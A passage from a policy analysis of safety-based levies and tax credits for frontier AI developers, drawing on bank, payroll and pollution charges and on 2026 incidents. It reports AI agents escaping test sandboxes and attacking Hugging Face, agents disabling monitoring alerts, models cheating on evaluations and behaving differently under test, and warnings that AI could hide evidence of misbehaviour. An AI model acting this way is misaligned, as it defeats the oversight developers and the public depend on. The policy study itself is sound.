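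Washington also offers some evidence on who ends up paying. Anderson and Meyer found that employers passed most of their industry's average tax on to workers through lower pay, but could pass on much less of the difference between their own rate and the average. Likewise, AI developers could pass on a levy they all paid, but a developer rated worse than its rivals would probably have to absorb most of the extra charge. Guo (2023), in *Payroll Tax Incidence*, found that employers whose own rates went up hired fewer people. If a badly rated AI developer also cut back, that would help slow the race.

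Unemployment insurance claims are frequent, employers clearly notice the rate they are charged, and the tax probably prevents some layoffs. But the tax is based on claims, which employers can reduce by contesting them, without keeping anyone in a job. WorkRise, a US research network on jobs, suggests instead basing it on changes in the total hours that an employer's staff work. Contesting claims would then not lower the employer's tax.

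### Bank failures

Bank failures resemble AI disasters more closely than injuries or layoffs do, because they are rare and expensive. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a US bank fails, had to charge every bank the same rate when it was created in 1933. After a wave of failures in the 1980s ran down its fund, the United States moved to premiums based on risk. According to an FDIC staff history, the agency revised its premiums for large banks in 2011 and for small banks in 2016, after dealing with hundreds of failures in two crises.

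The 2016 rule, the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016), covers small banks that have had insurance for at least five years. It bases their premiums on a statistical model of the chance that a bank will fail within three years. In simplified form, the rate is

u + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …

where u is the same for every bank, each x is a financial measure, such as how fast the bank has grown in the past year, and each w is a weight that reflects how well that measure predicted past failures. Government examiners also give each bank a grade, known as a CAMELS rating, that covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grade sets a minimum and a maximum premium. If a good grade limited a bank to between 3 and 16 cents per $100 and the formula gave 20 cents, the bank would pay 16.

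The formula uses figures that banks already report, as the ABA Banking Journal (2015) explained when the FDIC first proposed the rule. A bank could download a calculator to work out its own premium. Some commenters wanted examiners' grades to count for more, according to the FDIC's revised proposal (2016).

It is hard to say how well the scores identify banks that will fail. The FDIC built the model partly from the failures that followed the 2007 crisis, so it should fit those failures well whether or not it can predict new ones. The model then had few new failures to predict. When the FDIC (2022) raised its premiums in October 2022, it described a prolonged period without bank failures. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed five months later, but it was far too large for the small-bank formula, which applies to banks with less than $10 billion in assets. PolicyRisk's *FDIC Trims Bank Assessment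 Fees to Avoid Overcharging After Failures* describes the special charge that the FDIC then imposed on banks with large uninsured deposits. The charge helped pay for losses that it came too late to prevent.

The history of risk-rated bank premiums shows that before a regulator can score the risk of rare disasters, it needs records of hundreds of earlier failures, standard accounts from every bank, and an outcome that nobody can dispute. Even with all three, the bank regulator had to revise its premiums after each crisis. This history doesn't show whether banks took fewer risks to get lower premiums.

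The 2022 increase also shows the value of charging before losses arrive. The FDIC raised premiums while banks were healthy and planned to keep them up until its fund reached 2% of insured deposits. A state insurer for AI would have to build its fund the same way, by charging developers that had not yet caused a disaster.

### Sugar in soft drinks

In March 2016 the British government announced a levy on soft drinks, to start in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers would pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below that. Fruit juice, milk-based drinks and small producers were exempt.

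*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) uses 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites. Before the levy was announced, 52% of the drinks it could affect were above the 5-gram threshold. The table shows how that share changed relative to a continuation of the earlier trend.

| | Drinks the levy could affect (percentage points) | Exempt drinks (percentage points) |
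|---|---|---|
| 50 days after the announcement | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| 50 days before the levy began | −19.5 | −5.8 |
| 50 days after it began | −30.7 | −6.9 |
| February 2019 | −33.8 | −7.9 |

More than half of the fall in the share of drinks above the UK soft drinks levy's sugar threshold came before anyone had paid the levy. By February 2019, only 15% of the drinks were still above the threshold. The estimate of the earlier trend rests on about six months of data, and the share also changed a little among exempt drinks. Subtracting that change still leaves a large fall of about 26 percentage points. A separate analysis of one supermarket, *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy on the soft drink marketplace, 2017–2020*, found that the share of drinks below the threshold kept rising slowly until March 2020.

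People also bought drinks with less sugar, which supermarket listings alone don't measure. Scarborough and colleagues cite a Public Health England analysis in which the average sugar content of soft drinks, weighted by sales, fell 29% between 2015 and 2018. Voluntary campaigns have done less. One in Austria increased the number of drinks below its sugar target by only 13% in seven years.

Manufacturers criticised the levy but promised to cut sugar to avoid the higher rate, according to *The Untapped Power of Soda Taxes*. A company that sold 100 million litres a year of a drink with 5.1 grams of sugar per 100 ml owed £18 million, and could reduce that to zero by cutting the sugar to 4.9 grams. Because further cuts saved no more tax, many companies did just enough, and a cluster of drinks appeared between 4.5 and 5 grams.

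The two years' notice gave companies time to change their recipes. Notice of a tax on chips would give AI developers time to stock up, so advance warning helps only if preparing for the charge means doing what the regulator wants. The levy also worked because sugar is easy to measure, already appears on the label, and can be replaced with sweeteners. AI developers have no equally easy way to make a system safe without giving up some of its performance.

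### Nitrogen oxides in Sweden

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large power stations, factories and waste incinerators for the nitrogen oxides they emit, which damage people's lungs and acidify soil and water. The rate started at 40 kronor a kilogram. The government returns almost all of the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so a plant gains money if it emits less than average per unit of energy and loses money if it emits more.

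*Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years of the charge. By 2007 they had halved, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. The charge probably didn't cause the whole drop, since the plants had also faced individual emission limits since 1988 and the figures include no comparison group.

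The plants covered by the charge produced 77% more energy in 2007 than in 1992, partly because the charge was extended to more plants, so total emissions hardly changed. The refund contributes to this problem because it rewards plants for producing more. It makes each unit of energy cleaner without discouraging production.

Measurement accounts for much of the scheme's success. Every plant has to monitor its emissions continuously, which in the early years cost each plant between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor a year. Monitoring made up about a fifth of the scheme's total cost. In a survey of 114 plants, about a third of the reductions cost little or nothing, because operators could see the effect of small adjustments to the combustion process. Energy companies cut emissions slightly more than their costs would predict, but chemical and food plants cut less, emitting 235 kilograms per gigawatt-hour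 when the cheapest level for them was about 100. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that managers in those industries had more pressing concerns than how they produced their energy.

Refunds also make a high charge easier to pass, because polluters resist it less, as Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience of NOx abatement*, argue. But they only work well when there are many plants. If the charge is t and a plant produces a share s of the group's energy, the plant saves only

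t·(1 − s)

by emitting one kilogram less, because its own refund shrinks too. The largest owner in Sweden has never had more than 12% of the total, so it saved at least 35 of the 40 kronor.

Suppose that, in the four-developer example, the state returned the revenue from a safety-rated levy in proportion to the compute each developer bought. Each developer has a 25% share, so one that cut its levy by $1 would lose 25 cents of its refund and keep 75 cents of the saving. The safety programme costs a developer $4 billion, including its lower chance of winning, so its levy rate would have to fall by more than 28 percentage points, instead of 21, to make the programme worthwhile. If all four developers had the same rating, each would get back exactly what it paid and would go on spending $18.75 billion on compute, as if there were no levy.

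The refund would also discourage developers from sharing safety methods. At a 30% levy, helping a rival improve its rating from 1 to 0.5 would cut the rival's payment by $2.8 billion and the helper's refund by $700 million. Refunding the same amount to every developer would preserve most of the levy's restraint on compute, but would attract companies that entered only to collect the refund.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

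A safety-based levy on frontier AI could easily meet the condition on rates. The 22-point discount in the example is worth $4.1 billion to a developer, far more per company than the difference of $290 a worker between the best and worst employers in Washington.

In AI, only compute meets the condition on measurement. A regulator could count it much as Sweden monitors emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster.

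The losses that matter in frontier AI are too infrequent to base a levy on. Charging for near misses instead would give developers a reason to hide them, just as risk-rated workers' compensation premiums give employers a reason to hide injuries. The incentive would be stronger for AI developers because each would have billions at stake.

A levy based on safety practices would work more like the grades examiners give banks, but the regulator would not have hundreds of past failures to check its grades against. An AI regulator could still divide the work as the FDIC does, using a formula for what it can count and having examiners set limits on the result.

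## Scoring a developer's safety, and how the score can be gamed

AI developers don't keep standard safety records like the accounts bank examiners rely on, so a regulator setting a safety-based levy would have to build a score from other evidence. A developer could raise its score on every kind of evidence without making its systems safer.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who can check it | How to raise the mark without becoming safer |
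|---|---|---|---|
| Money or compute spent on safety | Effort | An auditor with the company's accounts and computing logs | Relabel ordinary research |
| Safety staff | Effort | An auditor with payroll records | Change job titles, or hire people and ignore them |
| Published procedures | What the developer has promised | Anyone can read them, but only insiders see whether staff follow them | Promise little, in vague words |
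| Tests of dangerous abilities and of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) | How the model behaves during the test | Outside testers with access to the model | Train on similar tests, or report only the best attempt |
| Security audits | Whether one team found a way in | Security firms and government institutes | Limit the auditors' time or scope |
| Incident records | The failures that somebody noticed | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Look less closely, or keep quiet |

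### Spending, staff and promises

People can disagree about how much a developer spends on safety. OpenAI pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, and Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, later claimed that the company had broken the pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. To settle the dispute, an auditor would need records of every large computing job and a rule for which jobs count as safety work. In the four-developer example, 20% of a developer's budget is $3.75 billion, so a lot of money would depend on that rule.

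Headcounts have the same problem. The film *The AI Doc* estimates that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on safety, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A developer could multiply its safety headcount by including everyone who teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A headcount also doesn't show whether safety staff can speak freely. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside investigation of its agents, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. The dismissals lowered the count by only three, but the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

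Published procedures are easier to check, but each developer writes its own. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had broken its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had crossed the framework's threshold for high cybersecurity risk, and the group found no sign of the safeguards against a model going rogue that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. If a levy gave developers a discount for keeping their promises, the developer with the vaguest promises would find it easiest to earn.

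### What tests and audits can show

Tests are more useful than spending or promises because they measure the system itself, but their results are still hard to turn into a score. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's cheating (METR, 2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test's particular setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

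A developer that runs its own tests can also choose which results to report. A model that passes an alignment test one time in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so a regulator would need to see the results of all ten.

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, raise a different problem because a model can score well by being weak. A levy based only on these abilities would work like a tax on progress, and a careless developer with a mediocre model would pay less than a careful one with a strong model. The score would have to measure a model's safeguards relative to its abilities.

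Security audits tend to find more weaknesses when the auditors work longer and harder. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that no attacker could use them. It kept working and combined the weaknesses with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Had CAISI stopped earlier, the product would have looked safe. In 2026 testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and three weeks attacking those inside OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both, according to METR's list of publications (2026). A levy on each weakness found would give developers a reason to prefer short audits. It would be better to charge for weaknesses that a developer knows about and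 hasn't fixed by a deadline.

### What the law requires

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits. Its law, enacted in July 2026, is stricter in this respect than those of California and New York, which don't require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From January 2028, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, sets out the terms:

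- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings.
- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may insist that it reads them on site and takes no notes.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The auditor checks mainly whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so the audit could verify the "published procedures" part of a score but not how good the procedures are. The penalty for skipping the audit or breaking the framework is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, far less than the $4.1 billion discount in the four-developer example. Illinois also charges large developers a share of what the law costs to administer, and could one day vary that fee with safety.

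California regulates the auditors instead. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September creates a public registry of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits that the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year, but the summary of the final law has neither rule. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with a company days after giving it a generous report, unless a regulator decided that the general rules on independence forbade it. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law.

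The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through appointed experts, and request access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue held for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission could use the same powers to check scores for a European levy.

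The US and British government institutes have technical staff but, so far, no comparable powers. They test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. That works while a developer has little to lose from the results, but a developer facing a higher levy could stop cooperating.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Late that month, six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that commits them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The Times of Israel reported that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settled and published the details.

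| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices from inside | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluate models and test them adversarially | Anthropic pays for the work |
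| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training by trial and error | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
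| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitor training runs by examining models' inner workings | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

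Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic itself says an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

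OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November and linked them to the White House accord. Its assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the pledge. They are brief pilots that give assessors no access to the company's internal messages, and none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the most important thing to assess for a levy. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's control over the work.

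Still, some of Apollo's terms are worth copying. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A regulator could build on this by treating any claim that an outsider can't check as false, so that a developer would get no discount for a practice it wouldn't let anyone verify.

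METR has published several outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two of them since the September pledge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes how, for earlier reviews, Anthropic gave METR unredacted text, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This openness suits a developer that wants to learn about its own mistakes, but a developer might be less forthcoming if guarded answers could save it billions. The quality of today's voluntary reviews is therefore a poor guide to how reviews would work under a levy.

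### Testing a score on the incidents of 2026

The Future of Life Institute already scores developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Also in July, both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

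In the more serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models also reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems.

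The index may still have ranked the companies correctly despite these incidents. A developer that tests its models harder and checks its logs more often will find more failures, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which got failing grades, may have had incidents that nobody noticed. But a levy based on the index would have given its largest discounts to the two companies that had to explain break-ins.

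Part of the problem is that an index may rely on developers' own answers to a questionnaire. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's answers for the 2025 edition. Asked whether it had commissioned outside testing before release, OpenAI answered yes and named the US and British institutes and three private testers. A yes could mean anything from months of access to a hurried week. METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol would count, although OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. If that yes cut a developer's rating by 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, it would be worth $1.7 billion.

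Two other kinds of evidence might have revealed the risk of the July break-in beforehand. An auditor could have tried to escape the test environment before the agents did, and earlier incidents could have served as a warning. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that agents were escaping, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the evidence needed for a score was inside the company, and a regulator would have had to see it within weeks.

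An incident rule would also need a better definition than the one in the Illinois bill, under which developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. For most kinds of incident, the definition requires a death, an injury or damage of more than $1 billion, and the Hugging Face attack caused no known harm of that kind. The definition also covers, without any such harm, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers would be the first to decide whether it did.

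### Would a levy have kept the incidents secret?

After California subpoenaed it in October, OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state cited the figure in its November complaint. A spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified. Other developers will have noticed that the state sued the company with a published count.

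A levy tied to incidents would add to this pressure. If each reported incident raised a developer's rating by 0.01, then on a base levy of $5.6 billion each report would cost the developer $56 million, and 80 reports would cost $4.5 billion. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, so a developer that cared only about money would hide every incident.

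The levy would also reward developers for not looking for escapes. A developer that notices 80 of its agents' 100 escapes from control would pay $4.5 billion, while a more careless rival that notices 20 of 200 would pay $1.1 billion.

Some incidents would be easier to conceal than others. An outside victim may notice an attack and report it, as Hugging Face could. When an agent switches off a monitor inside the company, outsiders often can't know. Outside testers can also reveal incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that two testing partners had found models acting beyond the limits of their tests. Some of these tests intentionally use lowered safeguards. A levy should exempt such incidents, because charging for them would punish a developer for letting outsiders test its models at full strength.

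### Making honesty cheaper than hiding

Random audits would make hiding incidents riskier. Suppose a developer hides 20 incidents and auditors examine a random tenth of its test logs. They have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If finding one triggers a search of all the logs, a penalty of about $64 million per hidden incident is enough to make hiding all 20 unprofitable on average. A developer with only one incident to hide faces a 10% chance of discovery, so the penalty would have to be over $560 million, which the developer could pay because it is about 3% of its $18.75 billion budget.

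The auditors would have to be able to recognise an incident. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The logs would also have to be intact. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

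Employees may know more than any auditor. The Illinois law forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovering a single hidden incident from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter hiding it would fall from $560 million to about $113 million.

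A regulator could also charge less for incidents that a developer reports itself, as workers' compensation insurers do for small claims. If a self-reported incident counted at 30% of its weight, reporting one would cost $17 million, and the penalty needed to deter hiding it, at a 10% chance of discovery, would fall to about $170 million. But with a full discount, preventing self-reported incidents would save the developer no money. To encourage both reporting and fixing, the regulator could charge nothing for the first report of a new kind of failure, and the full amount if the same failure happens again after a deadline for fixing it.

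Such a discount may not persuade a developer to report an incident if other authorities can use the report against it. In Illinois, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but they go to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, who enforces the law. A developer that reported to save $39 million on its levy might still expect a lawsuit like California's, in which the state seeks profits as well as penalties. The levy law would have to limit how prosecutors can use a prompt and honest report, without protecting a developer that ignored earlier warnings.

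Several independent scorers can correct one another's mistakes. If three scorers each misjudge a developer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If all three rely on the same documents from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority will be hardly better than one scorer. The regulator should give the scorers different tasks and sources, with one testing models, another trying to breach the company's security, and a third reading logs and interviewing staff.

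Developers should not choose or pay their own scorers, since a scorer that wants to be hired again has a reason to score leniently. A regulator could assign scorers by lottery and pay them from the levy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives funding oversight as one of three reasons to tax AI, and warns that the tools for auditing AI are still immature. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and a charge of 0.1% on the four developers' $75 billion would raise slightly more. The money could not quickly train more people able to do the work, and California's registry will accept accountants as well as engineers.

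## Subsidies and tax credits for safety research

A government can also pay developers for safety work instead of charging them for neglecting it. A tax credit lets a company subtract a percentage of its safety research spending from its tax bill. A 25% credit cuts the cost of a dollar of safety research to 75 cents without changing the cost of making models more capable. A compute tax, by contrast, makes both kinds of work more expensive.

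A tax credit can make some safety work worthwhile for a developer by lowering its cost. In an earlier example, a testing programme was worth $1.25 billion to a developer. If the programme costs $1.5 billion, the developer drops it. A 25% credit cuts the cost to $1.125 billion, so the developer goes ahead.

A credit is a much weaker incentive for safety work that slows a developer down. The $2 billion safety programme in the levy example also lowers the developer's chance of winning from 25% to 23%, an expected loss of another $2 billion. A 25% credit would cover only $500 million of the $4 billion total. Even a 100% credit would leave the developer $2 billion worse off, so it would need a 200% credit to break even.

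Extra safety work may also achieve little in a fast race. Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute they devote to it. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, they would learn only about 60% faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule on speed.

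If developers keep spending the same amount of their own money on safety, a 25% credit raises total safety spending by a third, not fivefold, and in Gan's model they learn about 8% faster. On the same assumption, the state would have to pay 80% of the cost to get a fivefold increase. Its share would be $15 billion if the four developers each start by spending 5% of an $18.75 billion budget on safety.

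### How the money leaks

Some of the money pays for work that developers would have done anyway. Each of the four developers already spends $940 million on safety, so a 25% credit on all safety spending pays each one $234 million even if it does no additional work.

The credit can also fund capability work. A developer that is short of cash could spend the $234 million on chips for its next model, which would raise its capability budget by about 1.3%. The developers in the example wouldn't do this, because they can borrow whatever they need and have already invested up to the point where another dollar would return less than a dollar. But even a developer that doesn't divert the money could use the credit to hire an outside testing firm, which would free the employees who used to run the tests to help build the next model.

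Subsidising one company's safety work can also lead another company to do less. Tsoy models everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. If the firms that build products on a model do some safety training, they cut it back when the model's supplier does more, and the final products are no safer. In that case, a government should subsidise the product firms. If those firms do no safety training, subsidising the supplier works better. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, while fines and audits reduce profits, but subsidies need public money. Tsoy suggests raising some of it by taxing the same companies.

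### A 25% credit for rising safety budgets

In March 2025, a US advocacy group called Americans for Responsible Innovation set out to persuade Republicans to include a safety credit in their budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25% credit that would expire after ten years. To qualify, a developer would have to:

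- spend more on safety and security research than in the previous year;
- publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- maintain a public scaling policy that explains how it assesses risks, protects its systems and responds to incidents.

The research could fall into any of eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, fairness, data privacy and how people work with AI. A developer would probably choose projects that also help its products, such as making a chatbot easier to work with, over research on how to stop an escaped agent.

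The memo's wording allows two readings of the 25% credit. It could cover only the increase in a developer's safety spending, or the increase could make the developer eligible for a credit on all of its safety spending. If spending rises from $400 million to $500 million, the credit is $25 million on the first reading and $125 million on the second. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's explanation of the proposal for the group, gives the example of an invented company that gets a $10 million credit on $40 million of qualifying spending, which suggests the second reading. But it also calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income, and exempting $10 million of income saves only $2.1 million at the 21% federal rate.

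| Spending rises from $400m to $500m | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all spending |
|---|---|---|
| Credit comes off the tax bill | $25m | $125m |
| Credit amount is exempt from tax | $5.3m | $26.3m |

A credit on all spending could cost the state $125 million for $100 million of extra safety work. It also creates a cliff, where a developer that spends $399 million gets nothing and one that spends $401 million gets about $100 million.

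A tax credit on only the yearly increase in safety spending wastes less money than a credit on all of it, but gives developers a weak incentive because this year's spending raises next year's baseline. With a 25% credit, a developer that spends an extra $100 million this year earns $25 million now and loses $25 million of credit next year. At a 10% discount rate, it gains only $2.3 million, or about 2.3% of the extra spending. A developer could also alternate between spending $300 million and $500 million instead of spending $400 million every year, and collect $50 million every two years without doing any more safety work.

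A fixed share of research spending would be a better baseline. If the credit covered safety spending above 5% of a developer's research budget, this year's safety work wouldn't raise next year's baseline much. Each extra dollar of capability research would raise the baseline by 5 cents and reduce the credit by 1.25 cents, which would act as a very small tax on racing.

### What a credit is worth to a company that pays no tax

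A credit that only reduces a tax bill gives OpenAI nothing this year, because it has no tax bill. If a developer can carry a $125 million credit forward and use it five years later, the credit is worth about $78 million today at a 10% discount rate. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of ever making enough profit to use it, the credit is worth about $19 million. Alphabet could use the whole amount at once, so the credit would favour established companies, just as the rules on losses do.

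Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that run at a loss. With a refundable credit, the government pays the developer for any part of the credit it can't use. With a transferable one, the developer sells the credit to a company that does owe tax. If the buyer pays 90 cents on the dollar for a $125 million credit, the developer gets $112.5 million and the buyer keeps the other $12.5 million. A refund costs the government the same and gives the developer more.

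Even a full refund would be small next to a frontier developer's costs. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, so $125 million would have covered less than 0.4% of that. The refund's effect would depend on whether managers based their decisions on the price of each safety project or on the company's total budget.

### Credits for customers and penalties for failures

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a system that combines a tax credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products and public safety programmes funded by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. It argues that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. According to the paper, AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and US politicians resist regulation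 because they think it would hold back only American companies.

The research credit proposed in *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies were already well funded, but the credit changed where they spent additional money. He thinks AI developers are in the same position, and says that OpenAI gave its safety team only 1% to 2% of its compute after promising 20%. The comparison is weaker for results, because a regulator can approve a drug for a particular disease, but nobody can yet certify that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. Doron Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft of the proposal, reports that it would start with broad categories of spending that the tax authority can verify and refine them later.

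Arbel's example of a customer incentive is a 10% tax credit on tokens from certified models. In the four-developer example, suppose the winner of the $100 billion prize could raise its prices by the whole credit. Certification would then be worth $10 billion to the winner, or an expected $2.3 billion to a developer with a 23% chance of winning. If certification required the $4 billion safety programme, no developer would seek it unless the credit were raised to about 17%.

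At that rate, all four developers would qualify and compete for a prize of about $117 billion, and each would raise its budget from $18.75 billion to $22 billion. A reward that a developer collects only if it wins encourages it to race harder as well as to be safe.

The sums the state takes back from unsafe developers may be too small to deter them. If a developer has received $125 million in credits and thinks it has a 1% chance of a serious safety failure, its expected repayment is $1.25 million. Public safety programmes funded this way would also receive money only after something had gone wrong. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft added surcharges for preventable risks, which the government could set as high as it liked.

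A government could put more money at stake by attaching safety conditions to tax breaks that developers already receive. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would require data centres to meet efficiency and sustainability standards to get tax benefits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Deducting the full price of chips at once, instead of over five years, is worth about 4% of their price to a profitable company. On $18.75 billion of chips, that is $750 million, six times the largest credit in the table. A developer without profits would lose much less by failing to meet the conditions.

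### Rewards compared with sanctions

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe developers with sanctions on unsafe ones. In its model, two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. A careful developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at speed s. If a careless developer wins, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability p. Developers in a larger population copy those that do well.

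Suppose s is 1.5, p is 60% and the whole prize is worth 100 to a developer that wins it at the careful speed. Two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each. A careless developer beats a careful one and gets the prize 1.5 times as fast, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it averages 60.

| Average payoff to a developer | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 0 |
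| It is careless | 60 | 30 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, but two careless developers get 30 each when they could have had 50. Han and colleagues show that this conflict between private and common interest arises, for a large enough prize, when

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)
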